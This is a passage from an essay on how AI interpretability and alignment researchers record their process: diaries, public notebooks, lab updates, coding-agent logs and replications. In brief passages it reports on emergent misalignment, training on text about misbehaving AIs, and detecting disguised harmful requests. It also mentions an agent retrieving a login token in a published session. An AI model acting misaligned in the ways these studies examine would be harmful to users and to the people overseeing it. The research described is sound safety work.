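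Later accounts are shorter still. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers the original discovery and Nanda's correction in a few sentences. That is enough for someone who needs only the result, but readers can't tell from it that finding the right labels took a narrow experiment on one move.

The result has held up well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that compact rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly accurately. One rule it gives as an example to search for is an empty C0 with the opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own on E2, which is exactly the pattern Nanda had found. So L5N1393 was a good guide to the rest of its layer, although Nanda could not have known that when he set aside his other work to study it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-tests published claims about probes, likewise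 finds the evidence for an internal board strongest when the labels are relative to the player. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also reports signs of an internal board in several larger language models.

The board explains only part of the network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the position, so it must also use other methods. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. They also cite earlier evidence that a version trained on championship games can treat the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it.

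### Hindsight

Nanda calls his narrative "somewhat stylised". He wrote it by turning his research notes into prose, relying on memory where the notes were thin. He can't recall exactly how he came to relabel the boards by player, but he thinks two observations together led him to it. The neuron was active on alternate moves within a game, though on odd moves in some games and even moves in others, and the colours on D1 and E2 were swapped in some of the top examples. Nanda is less sure of this step than of any other, though a reader who hopes to learn how to have such ideas would want it in the most detail.

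His two accounts also put events in a different order. In the technical post, he first notices that some neurons are active on every other move, then comes across L5N1393 while investigating further. In the diary, he finds L5N1393 by patching and notices the alternation while studying it. One of the diary's main lessons is that deep study of one narrow example led him to the general principle. If the order in the post is right, some of the credit should go to the aimless browsing that he describes as a tangent. The diary is also inconsistent on a smaller point, giving the number of games he used to find the top examples as 100 in the list of lessons and 50 in the narrative. These discrepancies don't suggest carelessness, since people simplify a story as they retell it and tend to do so in a way that supports the lesson they have drawn.

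Knowing the answer also changes which observations look like clues. The alternating heads were one oddity among several at the time, though they seem like an obvious hint to anyone who has read the table above. Another oddity was a pair of neurons in layer 7 whose large effects on C0 almost exactly cancelled out, and Nanda never found a use for that fact in the rest of the project. A reader who thinks Nanda should have spotted the heads sooner has to explain why he should have picked them over the neurons.

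Notes written at the time are the best remedy. Nanda wrote the note about linear probes before he knew the idea would work. The note also records that he had just decided to study a different neuron in detail, an awkward fact that would be easy to forget. Recorded predictions help in the same way. Nanda later learned that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had recorded a prediction that the nonlinear probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original paper, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Readers who didn't know about this disagreement might find "mine" and "theirs" such a natural choice that they would wonder what there was to discover.

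Researchers seldom write down what seems obvious to them, so even careful notes will miss much of what Collins called unrecognised knowledge. Nanda also saved the code he wrote as he explored, which fills some of these gaps because it contains steps he may not have thought worth describing.

### Lucky projects and failed ones

Even an accurate diary can mislead if researchers mostly write about projects that worked. Nanda warns against generalising from one example and thinks he got pretty lucky that his own project was so fruitful. *Finding Emergent Misalignment* is a 2025 account of how researchers discovered that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave much more broadly. Its writer also thinks the team was very lucky, because the discovery depended on at least a few separate steps, any of which could easily not have happened. The account exists partly because the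 finding was so surprising that people asked how the team had made it, and people are unlikely to ask that about a project that found nothing.

This kind of selection can make a risky habit look like good judgment. Suppose 20 researchers each skip their checks and spend a weekend on a hunch, and two of the hunches are right. Those two researchers have a result and a good story about being decisive. The other 18 have little to write about, so a reader who sees only the two diaries will think that skipping checks to follow a hunch always works. Nanda says he has no idea whether his advice on working fast is good, especially for beginners, who have less sense of which checks they can safely skip.

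Someone who read only the Othello diary would overestimate how much an expert usually gets done in a weekend, so it helps to read about the same researcher's worse periods too. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's activations into parts that people can interpret. The team could try to improve its results on some mediocre measures of success, but it wasn't clear that doing so helped. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year.

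A few researchers write up projects that failed. Adam Newgas took a sabbatical to learn AI safety research and posted *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* in June 2025. One project asked whether language models multiply numbers using a trick similar to one they use for addition. Newgas found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number, which would be useful for multiplying, but disrupting it had no significant effect on the answers. This illustrates why researchers patch and edit networks as well as probing them, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use for the task in question. In another project, Newgas measured how many random facts a small network could memorise, got about two bits per parameter, and later learned that this was already a standard result.

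These accounts are honest and useful, but short. They describe what Newgas tried and found, but include much less about the choices along the way. A commenter noted that Newgas had written up only projects that "still have something to say", and asked about the ones that were dropped earlier. The commenter had also looked for embarrassing blunders and hadn't really found any. The request is fair because newcomers tend to repeat the same mistakes, which experts may no longer notice.

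Other readers objected to the word "failed", since even a negative result is informative, so Newgas called the sequel *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*. It includes an attempt to make a model pay more or less attention to particular instructions by adjusting how "uppercase" their words looked to it. This seemed promising at first but didn't work on a more advanced model, and a second attempt with a different method did no better. Newgas still thinks the idea is plausible. The account shows learners how hard it is to know when to give up, though a fuller diary would explain why Newgas made a second attempt but not a third.

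### Why a project began

Nanda's diary starts after he chose his problem. Erik Jenner's reflections, posted in June 2024 alongside a paper on a chess network, cover the choice of problem in much more detail. Jenner and colleagues studied the part of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, that suggests a move without trying out variations. They found signs that this network looks ahead. Activations on the square where a piece would land two turns later often had a surprisingly large effect on the network's choice of move, and a probe could predict that later move with 92% accuracy.

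Jenner lists the motives for the project with rough percentages, and asks readers not to take the figures too seriously. About 35% was to get practical experience of interpreting complicated algorithms at a high level. Another 10% was to get a simple example of a network that had learned to search through possible moves, and 10% was to find out whether this happens naturally. Much of the remaining 45% was that the project seemed fun and had other benefits, such as learning new skills. Papers usually justify a project by its importance, so a newcomer may not learn from them how often researchers pick a problem partly because it looks enjoyable.

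The reflections also show where Jenner's expectations were wrong. Jenner had assumed that evidence of search would come together with an understanding of how the network worked. The team found decent evidence of look-ahead surprisingly easily, but after three to four months of full-time work spread over seven months, they still understood little about the network. They had also planned to probe for future board positions, but this was harder than Jenner expected because a linear probe's success depends heavily on how the researcher labels the board. Nanda's problem with black and white was an example of this.

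The early results were noisy, probably because the network could solve many of the chess puzzles by recognising familiar patterns. The team threw out every puzzle that a much weaker network could also solve, and the results immediately became cleaner. The remaining puzzles isolate whatever the strong network does that the weak one can't. This kind of filtering would be useful in many other projects, and Jenner gives enough of the reasoning for another researcher to reuse it.

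Jenner concludes that the project went pretty well as science but doesn't look great for its effect on AI safety, partly because the case for that effect got little thought at the start. The paper probably wouldn't include that assessment. But Jenner arranges the reflections by topic, so readers can't follow the project from one choice to the next as they can in Nanda's account. The reflections are also one person's view, and Jenner notes that the co-authors might not agree.

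Because the reflections are dated, later readers can check Jenner's guesses. The paper claimed only that the network represents future moves along one line of play. Jenner strongly suspected that it sometimes compares several lines, but had only anecdotal evidence. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since found evidence that the network does consider multiple lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead. One reply, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, disputes the original interpretation. Whether or not Jenner's suspicion was right, labeling it as a suspicion helps people trying to learn research taste, because it shows them how far an expert was willing to go beyond the data.

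### What a useful diary contains

These accounts are most useful where they let a reader reconstruct a choice. At each decision point, a diary should give the options the researcher saw, the one they took, their reason, and what they expected to happen. If the options come before the choice, readers can guess first, which turns the diary into an exercise. The reason should be the real one, even if it is that the alternative looked tedious or that the researcher was late for work.

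A note made at the time can be very short. Before training the probe, Nanda might have written something like "Colours may swap every turn. Could check more neurons, but will train on odd moves now. Expect over 95% if right, about 80% if wrong." It would have taken a minute, and readers would know how confident he was before he saw the result.

Dead ends are best described at the point where they happened, along with how long they took. If the writer collects them in a section on mistakes at the end, the main story will read as if the project went directly to its result. Confusing plots also belong where they came up. Nanda includes some of his, so readers can look at them before they learn how he interpreted them. It also helps to mark which passages come from notes and which from memory, as he does when he admits that he can't recall how the key idea came to him.

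The writer should also explain why they chose the problem, roughly how many other projects they tried in the same period, and why this one got a diary. A sentence such as "this was the only one of six that worked" would correct a reader's impression more than a general warning about luck. Links to the code and to any later, more careful version let readers check the result without making the diary more formal.

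Nanda reports that writing up the project took far longer than the 20 hours of research, which must put many people off. A researcher with only an afternoon could skip the routine steps and write up three or four decisions where a sensible colleague might have chosen differently.

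## Keeping a research notebook in public

Just before training a probe on Othello-GPT, Nanda wrote down an idea that could easily have been wrong. A public notebook consists of notes like that one, published before anyone knows how the project will end. Because each guess is already public, it is harder than in a diary to leave out a bad one or remember it as more tentative than it was.

In *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies*, Shoshannah Tekofsky (2022) argued for keeping a journal on the grounds that retrospectives miss what research is like, because memories are selective and narratives are biased. A journal avoids this, but it will contain many dead ends and little hindsight. She didn't think that mattered much, since people who find a journal too thin can stop reading it.

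### One person's journal

Tekofsky was new to alignment and had a research grant to study it. In her first entry, dated 2 December 2022, she admits that she doesn't know whether she is the right person for the grant. She promises to publish her confusions as well as her smartest ideas, and she forecasts how her own work will go:

| | Useful, already known | Useful, new | Useless, already known | Useless, new |
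|---|---|---|---|---|
| If she looks for unexplored approaches | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| If she follows established ones | 80% | 1% | 10% | 9% |

She says these numbers describe her intuitions more than reality, but they still explain why she accepted a likely dead end in exchange for ten times the chance of finding something new and useful. Six months later, she would have known the outcome and found it hard to recall what she had expected at the start.

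Three weeks later, in *Loose Threads on Intelligence*, Tekofsky (2022) reported that she had tried to work out what intelligence is, had no coherent answer, and wanted to move on to another question. She posted the pieces anyway. In one, she argues that a neural network could encode what a person wants, because neural networks can encode any computable function and brain activity is a computable function that encodes those wants. She then jumps to defining an aligned AI as one that has learned to map the encoded wants onto states of the world. She labels this jump "MAGIC LEAP" and says it seems true to her but may not be.

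In a paper she would have had to fill that gap or drop the argument. She left it visible, so a reader, Leon Lang, could ask about it. Lang suggested that she meant an AI that steers towards states that rank highly according to those encoded wants, and she agreed. Lang also doubted that anyone could measure such wants directly in the brain, and named an existing algorithm built on an idea she had only speculated about. A beginner working alone would struggle to get such detailed comments any other way.

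The entry records half-formed ideas better than research decisions. Tekofsky arranged it by topic rather than by day, so it is hard to see when each idea stopped looking promising. She divides problem-solvers into mechanical, computational and collective ones, which may have led her to the subject of her next entry, using collective human intelligence to align AI.

### Running threads

A thread of short notes takes less effort to write than a journal. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, a user can keep a single page and add notes to it for years. In one such thread, a researcher wonders why most papers that teach a model invented facts do so after its training is complete, when it would be more natural to add the facts earlier and then repeat the later stages of training. The usual way may just be easier, or people may have tried both and found little difference.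 If the reason is mostly ease, the researcher says, more people should try the alternative. Other users reply that repeating the later stages is a lot more work, and that only a big laboratory could do it in full.

In a few lines, the exchange shows a researcher trying to find out whether an experiment is worth running. The researcher mistakenly cites a paper as an example of the less common method, then writes "nvm" and explains that the paper used the other one.

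### Laboratory updates

AI companies publish informal notes too. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes the blog as "a lab notebook" for work that is too preliminary, specialised or fast-changing for a full paper. In *Announcing*, the launch notice, a member of the alignment team explains that OpenAI had more safety research than outsiders could see, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog.

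A typical entry is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. Earlier work by others had suggested that a model trained on text about misbehaving AIs may learn to misbehave. The OpenAI team made three versions of a model that had finished its first stage of training. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, one on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and gave the third neither set. All three then got the same training in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the versions scored in the expected order. When they carried out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the version that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour, and the team wrote that they had no good explanation for this.

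Publishing an early negative result and an unexplained finding is useful, but the entry is in effect a short paper, with a setup, results, limitations and a ready-made citation. The team justify one choice by saying that changes to the middle of training are less risky to test than changes to the start, so developers are more likely to adopt them. Readers learn little about what the team tried first or how confident they were beforehand. By late 2026 the front page of OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* described its contents as "informal updates", which seems more accurate than "lab notebook".

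The introduction to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A June entry concerns sparse autoencoders, which split activations into parts called features. Researchers normally apply them to one token at a time, which can produce thousands of features to read for even a short conversation. Three researchers instead averaged the activations over a whole turn. In their example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The features from the usual method mostly concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the top feature from the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description 77% of the time. However, they were worse for picking a turn out of a set of ten, with 74% accuracy against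 95% for the usual method.

This is a clear summary of a small result, but the researchers had already written a full paper on it. They say little about earlier workarounds except that they had "varying degrees of success", and someone at a real lab meeting would probably have asked about them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team began its own updates in 2024, inspired by Anthropic's, for replications, negative results and other work that did not meet its bar for a paper. The second update, from 2025, shows more of how a decision was made than the OpenAI or Anthropic entries do. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the team had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders but had no way to check whether the features were the true ones. They reasoned that if the technique was ever going to serve ambitious purposes, it should already make something new possible. So they looked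 for a practical task and chose detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data.

An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly. A probe limited to one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples, and a probe with about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then cut back their work on the technique. They explain that this result alone would not have been enough, but other groups had also reported failures, and they thought a real breakthrough should have been easier to find good uses for. They also describe what might lead them to return to it. Their explanation is more useful than the accuracy figures to a learner who wants to know when an expert gives up.

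Even so, some readers took the experiment to be the whole case for the change of view. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that it was a poor test of whether the technique captures a model's concepts. A team member replied that the change had many sources, and that it was awkward to present an overall judgment alongside research that was only one factor in it. Many research decisions probably have this problem, because a year of mild disappointments is harder to show in a figure than the results of an experiment.

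Outsiders need such reasons to make practical decisions. In the running thread described earlier, the researcher also asked Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, why it had dropped one of its lines of work. Redwood might have found something more promising, decided the old approach was a bad bet, or left it to another group. A newcomer choosing a project should react differently to each of these reasons, but can't tell from a list of results which one applies.

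### Open notebook science

Chemists tried a more complete version of this years earlier. Jean-Claude Bradley of Drexel University used to keep his research secret until publication and often applied for patents. According to Poynder's *Interview With Jean-Claude Bradley*, he decided the work was not having the impact he wanted. His collaborators did not want to work in the open, so he cut ties with them and started a public project online in 2005. A year later he named the approach open notebook science.

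The project, UsefulChem, included a wiki covering all the experiments his laboratory had done. According to *swarthmore talk on open notebook* (2007), the wiki was his students' actual lab notebook, so outside scientists could see the whole process. BioMed Central's *Jean-Claude Bradley Memorial Series* describes the aim as publishing the "entire primary record" of research. None of the alignment notebooks above is meant to be that complete. A reader who finds no record of a control experiment can conclude that nobody ran one only if the laboratory publishes everything. Bradley also saw completeness as a protection against error. In The Sceptical Chymist's conference report *ACS*, he argues that anyone can look into an odd result because nobody has filtered the data.

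Bradley died in 2014, and open notebooks remain niche, but some of the idea survives in ordinary programming tools. The chemist who writes chem-bla-ics (2019) used paper notebooks heavily before going digital, and now treats version control as an open notebook. Version control is software that stores every change to a set of files, along with a short message from whoever made it. The chemist keeps each change small and uses the message to explain its purpose, because it is essential to record why something changed as well as what changed. Most alignment researchers who write code already use version control, so they could do the same with almost no extra work.

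### How often, how raw and how sure

A notebook only has an advantage over a diary if the writer posts before knowing the result. Someone who runs two-day experiments and posts once a month will already know most of the results when they post. Tekofsky had posted three entries by 24 December. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists five posts from about a week in June 2026, after a gap of several months, which suggests that the team writes up its projects in batches. Researchers who don't want to post often can date their notes as they write them and release them together later, though readers then have to trust that nothing is missing.

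Researchers also have to decide how much to polish their entries. Tekofsky warned that her entry was rougher than she liked, because writing took time from research, and she suggested skimming it. OpenAI promised "rigorous research contributions" aimed at technical soundness. Tekofsky's standard is better for showing process, because researchers who must be sure a note is sound will tend to wait until they have the result. To help readers, a writer could open each entry with two sentences on the current question and what has changed since the last entry, and leave the rest rough.

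Marking confidence claim by claim works better than putting one warning at the top. Tekofsky says that she made up her three kinds of problem-solver and that a proper classification must exist somewhere. She says another comparison may be "a tautological non-insight". Readers can see which parts to doubt, whereas Anthropic's request to imagine a lab meeting applies equally to the strongest and weakest results on the page. For predictions, a percentage is better still, because someone can check it later.

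Corrections should go beside the mistake, with a date, and the mistake should stay. If a writer quietly fixes old entries, the notebook is no longer a reliable record of the research. Leaving corrections in the comments isn't enough, because many readers will never scroll down. For example, Lang persuasively argued in a comment that what Tekofsky called parameters and hyperparameters were really low-level and high-level features, but the entry still uses the old words.

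### What it costs

The most certain drawback of a public notebook is the time it takes. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attempts to preserve the research process, such as journals for negative results, failed because documentation was extra work and nobody rewarded researchers for doing it.

Embarrassment may keep more people from starting a public notebook than admit it. In an interview with Akash before the journal began, Tekofsky argued that a young field needs people to share ideas that sound stupid, because a community can filter odd ideas more easily than it can come up with more of them. That is plausible, but filtering takes time, usually that of experienced researchers. Tekofsky also worried about the influence of approval. Her first journal entry opens with a YouTube performer whose audience gradually rewarded him into extreme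 eating, and she asks how new researchers can avoid being led in the same way. She hoped that committing to her principles in advance would protect her. People who post often need that protection more, since readers score every entry.

Another fear is that a rival will use the notes to publish first. In *research notes oct 2024*, a set of rough notes on alignment projects, Case (2024) asks readers to cite the page and links to an archived copy that proves its date. The archived copy shows who had an idea first, but it can't stop a faster team from publishing the result. Tekofsky replies that openness saves other people from repeating dead ends, and that she wants somebody to solve alignment. The field may well gain when a faster team takes over an idea, but a doctoral student who needs a first publication bears the loss alone. It seems reasonable for that student to share dead ends at once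 and hold back the most promising idea until the main experiment is done.

Readers may also repeat a tentative number without its disclaimer, as if it were established. Waiting to publish has drawbacks too. In the discussion that Marks joined, one commenter described experiments from 2023 which found that linear probes classify well but mostly pick up spurious correlations, and that researchers can't use their directions to steer a model. The findings appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and the commenter thought they deserved more attention, given how much work on sparse autoencoders followed. When another commenter questioned an unproven training method in the DeepMind update, the team said they would have checked it further if they were continuing that work, but thought it better to release it than not, which lets readers treat the method as a suggestion.

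Hazardous results are harder to handle in a notebook than in a paper, because the writer starts publishing before knowing what the work will turn up. A researcher who finds a reliable way to defeat a company's safeguards should tell the company before publishing it. Researchers should decide before starting which kinds of results will stay private, because it is harder to judge once they are excited about a result. Another worry is that future models may train on what researchers write about misbehaving AI. An experiment in OpenAI's March entry tested the effect of such training, and most of it disappeared after further training, so on present evidence this is a weak reason to keep a notebook private.

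### Transcripts from coding agents

At Swarthmore in 2007, Bradley predicted that machines would do more of the scientific process, and that this might lead scientists to release more of it openly. The first part has come true for much computational work because of coding agents, AI systems that take a request in ordinary language, then write and run code to carry it out. The agent's work in each session is logged. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), which collects hundreds of thousands of these sessions from the code-hosting site GitHub, a log contains the person's prompt, the agent's written reasoning, and every command with its result.

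Some programmers publish their logs. *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* (Willison, 2025) introduced a tool that turns sessions with Anthropic's coding agent into web pages. Willison had Claude write the tool and linked many of the changes in its public history to the conversations that produced them. He used to record the background to a project in written comments, but now the conversations show what he asked for, what Claude suggested and which decisions followed. Alignment researchers don't seem to do this regularly yet, even though many of their experiments are code.

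A transcript is especially useful because it records failures without anyone having to write them down. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. Liu and colleagues examined 24,008 attempts by AI agents at machine learning research tasks and found that failed attempts accounted for 90% of the cost. Readers also need to see the failures to judge how far to trust the success. *XScientist* (2026), which proposes a format for such records, points out that someone who sees only the final experiment can't know whether the measure of success changed midway or a failed comparison was dropped without mention.

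Public transcripts still show only a selection of sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) gathers them from projects that store their agent conversations alongside the code. Developers have to install a logging tool and choose to save its records, which, as *AgentLogs* notes, biases the sample towards successes. To protect developers' privacy, another collection removes the prompts, the commands' inputs and the agent's output before release, but this also removes most of what a learner would want. In one session that Willison published, an agent worked out how to fetch a login token from a computer's password store. The command is harmless to print, but printing the token could have given readers access to the account.

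Length is also a problem. Willison's example of a long transcript runs to 12 web pages, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may find such logs illegible. Liu and colleagues propose software that reads each conversation and sorts its contents into questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction, marking what came from the person and what came from the AI. AI agents given the resulting packages, which also include code and data, answered 93.7% of questions about a project correctly, compared with 72.4% when given the paper and its code. On open-ended tasks, the record of earlier failures sped agents up but could also stop a capable one from trying anything very different. People may not respond the same way, though a novice might treat an expert's dead ends as off limits.

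A summary can also end up replacing the full record. In *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, a programmer describes telling the agent to keep its own transcript, but the agent either failed to do so or wrote summaries instead. The full logs were already on the computer, but the software apparently deletes them after 30 days, so anyone who wants to keep them would need to copy them before then.

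No log contains the thinking that a person never typed. *Soei* (2026), a system for monitoring coding agents, lists a project's intent among the things that transcripts leave out. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use an agent on unfamiliar code, collected 380 prompts and screen recordings, and then asked the developers to explain what they had done. For eight, understanding matched performance. One of the other two passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while the other passed few and explained it well. The sample is small, but anyone who had only the code and its test results would have misjudged how well those two understood their solutions.

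Suppose Nanda had done the Othello project with an agent. The log might contain the instruction "train linear probes on odd and even moves separately, at layer 6", followed by the code and an accuracy close to 100%. It would not include the neuron that had suggested the idea, the more cautious check he skipped, or that he was late for work. The agent's written reasoning wouldn't supply this information either, because it would explain how the agent had understood the request, not why Nanda had made it.

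The simplest remedy is to type the reason and the expected result into the prompt, like the one-minute note suggested earlier for diaries. The log then shows the guess directly above the actual result.

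## Replicating a published result step by step

Someone who replicates a published result knows roughly what they should find. This makes a replication similar to a worked example, a problem shown with the steps of its solution, except that the paper leaves out some steps and the learner has to fill them in. In original research, an unexpected number could be a discovery or a bug, and a beginner has little basis for telling which. In a replication it is usually a bug, and the size of the discrepancy sometimes helps identify the cause. For example, someone who trains linear probes on Othello-GPT and gets only about 80% of the squares right has probably labelled the discs by colour instead of by player.

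### Guided exercises and open replications

ARENA, a training programme for people who want to do technical work in AI safety, publishes coding exercises that reproduce results from the field, including a set on Othello-GPT by Nanda and Callum McDougall. In a typical exercise, the learner writes one function, runs a supplied test to check that it works, and can open a hidden solution when stuck. Learners find mistakes within minutes, and they know which piece is wrong because each one is tested separately.

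In an open replication, the learner starts from the paper alone and has to decide what to build first, which details matter and how to test each part. If the paper's code is public, the learner can run it instead, but that teaches much less. One interpretability researcher, who had rebuilt other people's experiments while writing a software library, recommended writing the code from scratch because this makes bugs and poor design choices in the original much easier to notice. The researcher also warned that this takes a lot of time and earns little credit.

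Guided exercises and open replications suit different stages of learning. The solution to a guided exercise is clean code, so it doesn't show how its writer got there or what went wrong on the way. A learner who has never trained a probe should still start with a guided exercise, because an open replication can go wrong in many places at once.

### Eight months on one paper

Matthew Rahtz chose a hard paper to reproduce, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In it, a program learns a task from a person who watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A network called the reward predictor learns from these choices how much reward to give each moment. The program then learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to collect as much predicted reward as it can.

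In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz says he expected the reproduction to take three months as a side project, an estimate he thought was pessimistic. It took about eight, partly because other things came up. Getting the code to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first implementation. He was horrified to find that he had spent about $850 on cloud computing, even with free compute time on his university's machines.

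The worst bug cost him a couple of months. The basic program was finished, but training kept failing. The obvious suspect was the reward predictor, but it was predicting people's choices accurately. The mathematics of the method shows why that check could miss a serious fault. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the predictor gives to clips A and B, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

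The predictor's accuracy depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If it adds 10 to the reward at every moment, the totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, and its accuracy stays the same. But the program learns from the rewards themselves, which are now far too large. Researchers deal with this by normalising the rewards, subtracting their average and dividing by their typical spread.

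Rahtz found one normalisation bug by asking why a change had helped so much. He had tried giving the network the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves, and training improved a lot. He could have carried on with the new version, but he was confused that it made such a big difference on such a simple task. Then he realised that subtracting one frame from the next removes the background, because everything that hasn't moved becomes zero. If that helped so much, the raw pixel values were probably causing trouble, which normalising should have prevented. The frames went into two training loops, one for the program and one for the reward predictor, and he had forgotten to normalise them for the second. The rewards had a normalisation bug too, which he found only when he finally examined the predicted rewards closely.

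For two months, Rahtz knew from the published result that something was wrong, but not where. He also learned late in the project that correct code can fail. He reran three copies of a job that had worked before, changing only the random numbers, and just one succeeded. If working code succeeds a third of the time, three runs in a row will all fail about 30% of the time. A learner could easily spend a week looking for a bug that isn't there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* describes this as a general problem in the field, caused by randomness in the test environments as well as in the methods. Rahtz had to repeat every experiment, so each idea he tested on the video game Pong cost about $15.

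Slow runs also changed how he worked. When a program gives an answer in seconds, trying the first idea that comes to mind is faster than thinking carefully. Some of Rahtz's runs took 10 hours, so one guess a night could use up a week. He switched to spending half an hour or more on the possible explanations before starting a run, and sometimes several days. To keep track of them, he divided his work log into four parts:

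- the specific output he was working on;
- his thoughts, including hypotheses and what to try next;
- the runs in progress, each with the question it was supposed to answer;
- the results, grouped by type of run.

His early notes were sparse, but by the end he was trying to log everything that went through his head. This took a lot of time, but he thought it was worth it, partly because he sometimes had to connect a result with a thought from weeks earlier. Writing down what question each run will answer is probably the most useful part to copy, since anyone who can't do that shouldn't start a 10-hour run.

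### From a replication to a new result

Othello-GPT is an easier choice, because the network is small and most of the experiments are quick. In 2025 a chess player who was new to interpretability replicated the main results to practise the basics, using a 6×6 board instead of the usual 8×8. Game length and the number of squares both grow with the square of the board's side, and the computation needed grows with roughly the cube of those, or the sixth power of the side. The smaller board therefore needed about (6/8)⁶, or 18%, of the computation.

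The newcomer trained a network on two million random games. Its top choice was illegal 0.03% of the time, compared with 0.01% in the original work. Linear probes classified each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's with just over 98% accuracy. The newcomer also found a neuron that was active when F2 was empty, F3 held an opponent's disc and F4 held the current player's, which makes F2 a legal move. Nanda had found the same kind of pattern in L5N1393.

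Puzzlingly, a probe trained only to tell the two players' discs apart did worse than one made by combining the general probes. The newcomer offered the guess that empty squares might supply useful information, and continued with the more accurate probe. The replication left out the experiments that edit the network's activations, so it didn't test whether the network used its representation of the board.

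By the end, the newcomer had a trained network, working probes and plotting code. The replicated results mostly concerned how the network uses the board to choose a move, so the newcomer's new question was how it works out the board in the first place. One theory, that each layer applies one more move of the game, would require 31 layers, but this network had eight and seemed to need only about five. The newcomer then trained a lot of probes that turned out not to be very useful, and got bogged down.

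The deadline for an application task helped the newcomer get a result in 16 hours over two days. The task, a short research project, was for MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. The newcomer settled on a much narrower question, how the network determines which squares are empty, and measured how much of each attention head's output lay along the directions that the probes used for empty squares. One head stood out, and it dealt mainly with a single square, D5. If someone had already played there, the head attended to that move and marked the square as occupied. Otherwise it attended to the first move of the game and marked D5 as empty.

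The newcomer called the conclusion at the end of the 16 hours "fairly lacklustre", and follow-up work produced a clear one. The main problem was the assumption that the network kept information about position in its original form through every layer. The newcomer had tested the other probes for accuracy but not the position probe, which was useless by the layer in question. A new position probe made the mechanism much easier to see. It is still unclear why the network needs this head, since by the end of the first layer it already has the information about which squares are empty. Switching the head off would be an obvious next test.

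This finding concerns only one square on a toy board, but it was new, and it came from a newcomer's first real project in the field. Without the replication, the newcomer would probably have spent the 16 hours generating games and getting the probes to work. They read the literature only after the sprint, conceded that reading it first makes more sense, and found a paper on sparse dictionary learning, a more systematic way to look for features.

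### A replication that helped the original team

Nanda had replicated the best-known work on that method two years earlier. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model at Anthropic. The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the model's activations, x, into a longer list of features, f, most of which should be zero. The decoder, D, then tries to rebuild the activations from the features. Leaving out some details, training minimises

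(size of x − Df)² + λ × (sum of the features).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises every active feature, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Nanda's first few attempts failed because he had set λ too high. The symptom was easy to recognise, since almost all the features were dead (they never activated).

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, he reports training an autoencoder with 16,384 features for a layer of 2,048 neurons, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The main results seemed to hold. He looked at eight features, leaving out those that almost never activated, and six seemed interpretable, including one for title-case text and one for phrases like "and I". He says this wasn't a rigorous check.

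He also found that about 60% of his features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% in the autoencoder he took from the paper. He suggested that his simpler way of resetting unused features might be responsible. The rare features had almost identical encoder directions, and a second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, had nearly the same shared direction. He tried several ways to interpret this direction and failed. He also tried banning it, but the rare features then shared a new one.

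Nanda published all this and disclosed a bug in his own work. He had meant to keep every decoder direction the same length but had not done so properly, and he warned that this could have affected his other results. A learner might have fixed the bug quietly or put off publishing. Because he posted the puzzle, others could work on it, and one reader suggested in the comments that the rare features were becoming dead.

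Anthropic published an explanation in February 2024 that credited the replication. The rare features had never come to represent anything useful, so training pushed them to activate less. A few neurons are weakly active on almost all text, and a feature can stay off if its weights on those neurons cancel its input. The rare features all had such weights, which is why they pointed the same way. Anthropic also noted that most features in its own very wide autoencoders had become rare, so part of Nanda's discrepancy may have come from comparing his autoencoder with a narrower one.

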